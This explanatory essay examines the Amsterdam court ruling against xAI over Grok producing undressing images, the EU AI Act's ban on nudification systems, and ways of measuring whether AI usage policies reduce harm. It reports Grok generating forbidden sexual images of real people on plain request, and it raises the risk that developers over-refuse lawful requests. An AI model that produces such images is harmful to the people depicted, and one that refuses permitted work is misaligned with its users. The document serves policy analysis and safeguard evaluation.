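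xAI responded that it had tried the same prompts in the version of Grok built into X, which refused them. At the hearing it argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). It also said that the user makes the image and "uses Grok as a tool".

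### Why xAI lost

The judge, E.A. Messer, ruled against xAI on 26 March. Both sides agreed that Grok should not produce these images, so the terms of service did not resolve the dispute. Messer had to decide whether the companies were doing enough to prevent the images.

Their own statements did not fit together. xAI claimed that Grok could not generate child abuse material, but also that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance. It had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law forbids such material, so it had little basis for its first claim. The January measures apparently did not cover Grok's separate app. And Offlimits had made its video on the day that, by Messer's account, the companies sent their categorical denial. (Elsewhere the judgment dates that letter to 6 March.)

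One video is enough to refute a claim that Grok never fails, though it is poor evidence of how often Grok does. xAI might have done better to make a more modest claim and support it with a test, such as measuring the share of several thousand similar requests that Grok refused. Messer did not need to decide whether the picture of the girl was illegal, because the doubt about the safeguards was sufficient.

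The argument about users failed because, Messer held, a court can order a company to prevent harm without first deciding whether the company is liable for it. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the right party to stop the images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also stresses that xAI and X must prevent unlawful output even though other people type the prompts. But the ruling does not abolish the misuse defence. Offlimits had not asked for damages, and a victim who did would still have to argue about who was to blame.

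Messer based the ban on undressing real people on EU data protection law, because an image of a recognisable person is personal data. xAI's privacy policy helped give the Dutch court jurisdiction because it named xAI as the company responsible for Dutch residents' data. The clause sending disputes to Texas, which has caused much trouble for Americans suing over Grok's images, played no part.

### What the order requires

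xAI may not use Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands, even partially, without their explicit consent, or to produce child abuse material there. X may not offer Grok while it breaks the ban on undressing people, and X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, may not offer it while it breaks either ban. Each of the three companies owes €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The total therefore cannot exceed €30 million, and a company that complies pays nothing.

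*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the companies also had to explain in writing, within ten working days of receiving the judgment, how they had complied. This requirement may be as useful as the penalty, because it obliges xAI to describe its safeguards to an organisation that knows how to test them.

The ruling's ban on undressing legally protects only people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) says the ruling applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. Offlimits has a point in practice, since xAI cannot reliably block the undressing of Dutch residents while allowing it for everyone else.

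It is unclear whether xAI has appealed, what it told Offlimits or whether it has paid any penalty, so we don't yet know how well the order worked. In July the British MP Jess Asato tried the same approach, asking the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*.

### A rule for users is only one safeguard

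The EU has since written a similar duty into the AI Act. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Parliament adopted its own version on the day of the Amsterdam ruling.

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems built for other purposes if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to generate such images and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The developer must account for foreseeable misuse, including ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification,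 and must correct misuse that it observes or others report.

The preamble lists "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, alongside cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection, so a usage policy can count as one. But safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A company with a strict policy and weak filters would fail that test. A business that uses a system to make such images also breaks the ban. The AI Act's duties on users do not cover private, non-professional use, but other laws, including criminal law, may still apply.

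Developers of open-weight models may face a lighter duty. When someone bypasses their safeguards, the developers must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the model. This is fair to developers, who cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it, but it leaves a gap in protection for the kind of model offenders already prefer.

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It was too early to judge the law, but this illustrates Vergnolle's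 doubt about whether Europe needed new rules more than it needed to enforce the old ones. The same package of amendments postponed the duties for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

### The cost of demanding perfection

xAI was right that it cannot stop every malicious user. If its safeguards had blocked 99.9% of the 3 million images in the campaign group's estimate, about 3,000 would still have got through in 11 days. Read literally, the Amsterdam order exposes xAI to a penalty for a single one, if it undresses someone who lives in the Netherlands. The surest way to comply is to stop Grok from editing photos of people at all, which would also prevent a user from removing a stranger from a holiday picture.

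Messer replied that the companies would owe nothing if the images were as impossible to make as they claimed. That answers xAI's letter but not the wider objection, because a developer that had been open about its error rate would have the same difficulty with such an order.

Minnesota also tried a strict rule, which from 1 August 2026 prohibited companies from allowing users to create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts that the original photo did not show. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) mentions fines of $500,000. xAI sued and initially failed to stop the law, but an appeals court blocked it about a month later, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

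The EU's wording deals with the objection better because it requires effective measures, not a perfect record. Ireland had supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026). The final text exempts cartoonish depictions, images made with the person's explicit consent and certain medical uses. The ban on child abuse material also should not prevent legitimate safety testing where national law allows it, according to the text, which should make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not test for it.

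But the EU has not said how unlikely an image must be to count as "sufficiently" unlikely, and a company facing a fine of 7% of turnover may refuse lawful requests as a precaution. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The test method in China's technical standard for generative AI is worth copying here. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer, so a developer cannot pass by blocking everything. Europe should not copy the standard's coverage of political speech, but regulators could apply the same method to requests for edited photos.

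Offlimits had asked Grok in plain words for a video of a man taking his clothes off, so xAI was not being punished for failing to catch a clever attack.

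## How to test whether a policy reduces harm

One video was enough to prove that Grok's safeguards could fail. Showing that a usage policy prevents harm is harder, because nobody sees the fraud or the deepfake that didn't happen. An outsider can start by asking what would change if the company removed the rule, or kept the rule but removed the safeguards and enforcement behind it.

### Deleting the document, then the safeguards

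Suppose that OpenAI deleted its ban on self-harm and changed nothing else. ChatGPT would still refuse to describe methods of self-harm, because OpenAI trained it to. The classifiers would still flag dangerous conversations, and OpenAI could still suspend users under its terms of service. A teenager who had never opened the usage policy would notice no difference. Moderators would no longer have a public standard to cite, and a start-up building a companion app would lose a clause that its lawyers might have read. In court, OpenAI could no longer argue that a user who asked about suicide had broken that rule.

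Now suppose OpenAI kept the ban but removed the refusals, the classifiers and the moderators. The teenager would get an answer, and nobody at OpenAI would know. The company could still argue that the user broke the rules, although a court might be more likely to find the design defective. Grok came close to this in early January 2026, when it was producing images that xAI's policy forbade.

For self-harm, the safeguards provide nearly all the protection, and the document's separate value is mostly legal. But if Anthropic deleted its requirement that a qualified person can stop any dangerous machine Claude controls, no filter would make up for it, because the safeguard is a switch in the customer's factory. The test therefore works best on one rule at a time. Even then, it can miss the combined effect of a rule and a safeguard, as when a company deletes a comment and tells its author why.

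### A formula for harm averted

The deletion test shows where the protection comes from, but not how much of it there is. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

harm averted = harmful attempts × average harm per attempt × share deterred or stopped in time × share not displaced elsewhere

The average harm is what an attempt would cause, on average, if nobody stopped it. Suppose people try 10,000 times a year to defraud strangers with a chatbot, and each attempt would cost the victims $200 on average. Without any rule or safeguard, the victims would lose $2 million a year. The percentages in this table are also hypothetical.

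| Type of rule | Share deterred or stopped in time | Share not displaced | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 1% | 80% | $16,000 |
| Bans after the fact | 30% | 40% | $240,000 |
| Filter that blocks the request | 80% | 50% | $800,000 |

The few people who obey an unenforced rule probably won't look for another chatbot, so there is little displacement in the first row. A ban usually comes after the first fraudulent messages have gone out, and a committed fraudster will then switch to another chatbot. A filter acts before the harm, and some of the people it stops will give up.

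Doubling any of the four quantities doubles the result, so the most important is the one with the most room to change. The share stopped rises eightyfold between the first row and the last, so a company with no detection should start by raising that share. Once it has a good filter, going from 80% to 100% would add only a quarter to the benefit, whereas eliminating displacement would double it. But displacement is the quantity that developers find hardest to observe.

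When a company decides which rules to enforce first, the average harm per attempt may matter more than either. Ten attempts that would each cause $10 million of damage would together cause 50 times as much as all 10,000 frauds.

The formula gives misleading results if it is applied to messages instead of people's goals. Someone who gets nine refusals and then an answer has succeeded, but a count of messages would make the filter look 90% effective. The formula also leaves out the harm that enforcement does. If the filter blocked 100,000 honest requests at a cost of $1 each, its net benefit would fall to $700,000. With self-harm, displacement could make the filter harmful overall if a refusal sends someone to a chatbot that gives more dangerous answers.

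### Why ban totals cannot answer the question

The formula does not include the number of banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, which could mean that the company caught nearly every offender or only a small fraction of them. A rule would produce no bans if it deterred everybody or if nobody enforced it.

Prevalence is more useful because it includes violations that the company missed. An AI developer would ideally publish how often people ask for something each rule forbids and how often the model provides it. A fall in the first figure would suggest that the rule deters people, or that they have gone elsewhere. The gap between the two would show how much the refusals and filters stop. Neither figure measures harm directly, since one working piece of malware can do more damage than a thousand insults. The developer would therefore have to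 report both figures separately for each kind of misuse.

### How YouTube and Meta estimate prevalence

YouTube's violative view rate is an estimate of the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, leaving out spam. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube takes a sample of views each quarter and sends the videos to reviewers. Because YouTube samples views and not videos, a video that a million people watched counts for far more than one that hardly anyone saw.

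YouTube (2021) estimated that 0.16–0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. That share was more than 70% lower than three years earlier. YouTube also reported that its automated systems detected 94% of violating content, but that figure can only cover the violations it found. A random sample avoids this problem because reviewers also check videos that nobody has flagged, but the sample has to be large. If reviewers found 170 violations in a random sample of 100,000 views, the 95% confidence interval would still run from roughly 0.14% to 0.20%.

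The rate also depends on what the rules forbid. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate in 2025, though people were presumably watching much the same videos. A company could also lower its rate by dropping a rule, so readers need to know what the rules forbid as well as the rate.

Google retained the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method. Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) summarises his review, in which he called the method "thoroughly sensible". Barnett worked from company documents, interviews and summary data, so his review is better evidence about the statistics than about whether YouTube's reviewers judged individual videos correctly.

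Meta estimates prevalence on Facebook and Instagram in much the same way. For some kinds of violation, it takes more samples where it expects to find them, then corrects for the imbalance. When violations are so rare that even a large sample contains very few, it reports only an upper limit. In 2022 the accounting firm EY assessed Meta's enforcement figures and found them fairly stated.

An AI developer would need the same kind of correction, because the most serious misuse is rare. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and a classifier flags 100,000 of them. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 200 violations, which implies 20,000 violations among the flagged conversations. They also read 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations and find five violations, which implies another 4,950. Prevalence is therefore about 0.25%, and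 the classifier missed about a fifth of the violations.

The estimate of missed violations is based on only five conversations, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,500. But even a rough estimate gives the developer some idea of how many violations it misses, which it could not learn by counting bans.

Sampling intrudes on users' privacy, since reviewers would read conversations that gave no cause for suspicion. A developer could limit this intrusion by having a model read most of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) credits Anthropic with publishing insights from one million consumer conversations, so analysis on this scale is possible. But it also reports that IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, lack information from their customers about how people use those models. Such developers could not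 measure prevalence without their customers' help.

No AI developer appears to publish a regular estimate of how often people break its usage policy. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning comes closest, but it doesn't show how many broke a rule or whether ChatGPT responded well.

### What auditors check under EU law

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company meets each of its legal duties, including applying its terms diligently and assessing and reducing its risks. The company must give them access to its data and premises. Their overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The company must publish the report and, if the opinion is not fully positive, respond to the auditors'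 recommendations.

An audit of this kind can show whether a company enforces its rules as it claims to, but not necessarily whether fewer people came to harm, because a company can carefully follow procedures that don't work. The company also chooses its own auditor, though the law sets conditions on the auditor's independence. Chatbots don't need an audit unless the Commission has designated them.

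### What AI developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 questions, five of which concern usage policies. All 13 companies disclose who may use their models and which uses they forbid. Meta earned points only for those two disclosures, while Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points.

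OpenAI earned neither of the two points for enforcement, one for explaining how it enforces its policy and the other for disclosing statistics. According to Wan and colleagues, in 2024 it had described a mix of reviewers and automated systems that could lead to warnings, suspensions and bans. In the document it published with its o3 model in 2025, it said little more than that the model could refuse to create certain images. OpenAI's 2026 account of its scanning and human review would probably earn the first point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the statistics as "Not disclosed", and OpenAI still doesn't publish a worldwide total of bans.

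A full score on a transparency index doesn't show that a policy works. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for statistics because it published totals of bans, appeals and reversals, though it did not estimate prevalence. A company can also earn that point by admitting that it doesn't enforce its policy. That rule makes sense for measuring transparency, since the admission would be informative.

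The companies' wider disclosures fit the idea of a legal shield fairly well. All 13 publish their terms of use, and Wan and colleagues point out that these can help a developer defend itself in court. Only four tested their models' risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities, which help to sell the models.

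Companies have also become less forthcoming overall. Their average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because the researchers replaced more than half the questions and added new companies. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

### Signs that an outsider can look for

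Without prevalence figures, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of how seriously a company takes its rules. A company could do well on all of these and still have a filter that fails.

Every rule should have a named safeguard and somebody responsible for it. Otherwise the rule can fail for months because nobody is assigned to check it. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team is responsible for detection and monitoring, but doesn't say who is responsible for each rule. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they add to a model after its main training, and five matched them to particular risks. Only three published evidence of how well the safeguards worked, and none released enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

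The company should also accept duties of its own, specific enough for outsiders to check. Under the index's scoring rules, a single line reserving the right to close accounts does not earn the point for explaining enforcement.

Repeat offenders are the part of displacement that a developer can measure. It could publish how many banned users it later found on new accounts and how long it took to find them. OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account, and the internet provider Cox knowingly reconnected customers it had cut off for copyright infringement. In both cases, counting bans would overstate how many people the company had stopped.

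A company that publishes its failures gives a more balanced picture than one that describes only the attackers it caught. Anthropic reports how many bans it overturned, but not how many violations it missed. Google keeps a public log of changes to YouTube's enforcement report. In an entry from May 2024, Google revised data because of bugs in the reporting system, which suggests that someone checks the numbers.

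Outsiders also need permission to test the safeguards, because a company may not look for the weaknesses that matter most. Offlimits found a failure in Grok that xAI's lawyers had just denied. Klyman cites 2024 research that found none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its usage policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an address for reporting ways to get around its safeguards. This is useful, but it does not by itself protect the account of the person who found the flaw.

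The most persuasive sign is that a company keeps a rule even when it loses money by doing so, as Anthropic did with its two limits on the Pentagon. A ban that no paying customer minds is weak evidence of a company's priorities. A developer that grants some customers private exceptions could publish the number and type of exceptions without naming the customers.

### Two hard cases

Some rules protect both the company and the public. Anthropic, for example, requires independent limits on machinery that Claude controls. This makes workers safer in factories that follow the rule, and it lets Anthropic blame a factory that ignored the rule if a robot injures someone.

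The legal benefit to Anthropic does not make the rule less effective at preventing harm. But Anthropic can use the rule as a legal defence even if hardly any customers comply, so it has less reason to check whether they do. An outsider should therefore ask how many customers comply and how Anthropic knows.

Other rules may work without any safeguard, because large customers fear breaching a contract. Suppose 100 companies want a model to reject job applicants without human review, which the usage policy forbids. If 60 drop the plan on their lawyers' advice, but 20 of those then buy an unrestricted model instead, the rule has stopped 40 companies. Deleting it would then cause harm even if every filter stayed in place.

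An outsider could look for this effect by interviewing companies' compliance staff, or by using the dates in developers' published changelogs to compare what customers do before and after a rule changes. But the effect may not last. Lawyers advise their clients on the risks they actually face, so they will eventually stop worrying about the clause if a developer never acts against a large customer. To keep the rule working, the developer must be willing to lose a valuable contract over it.
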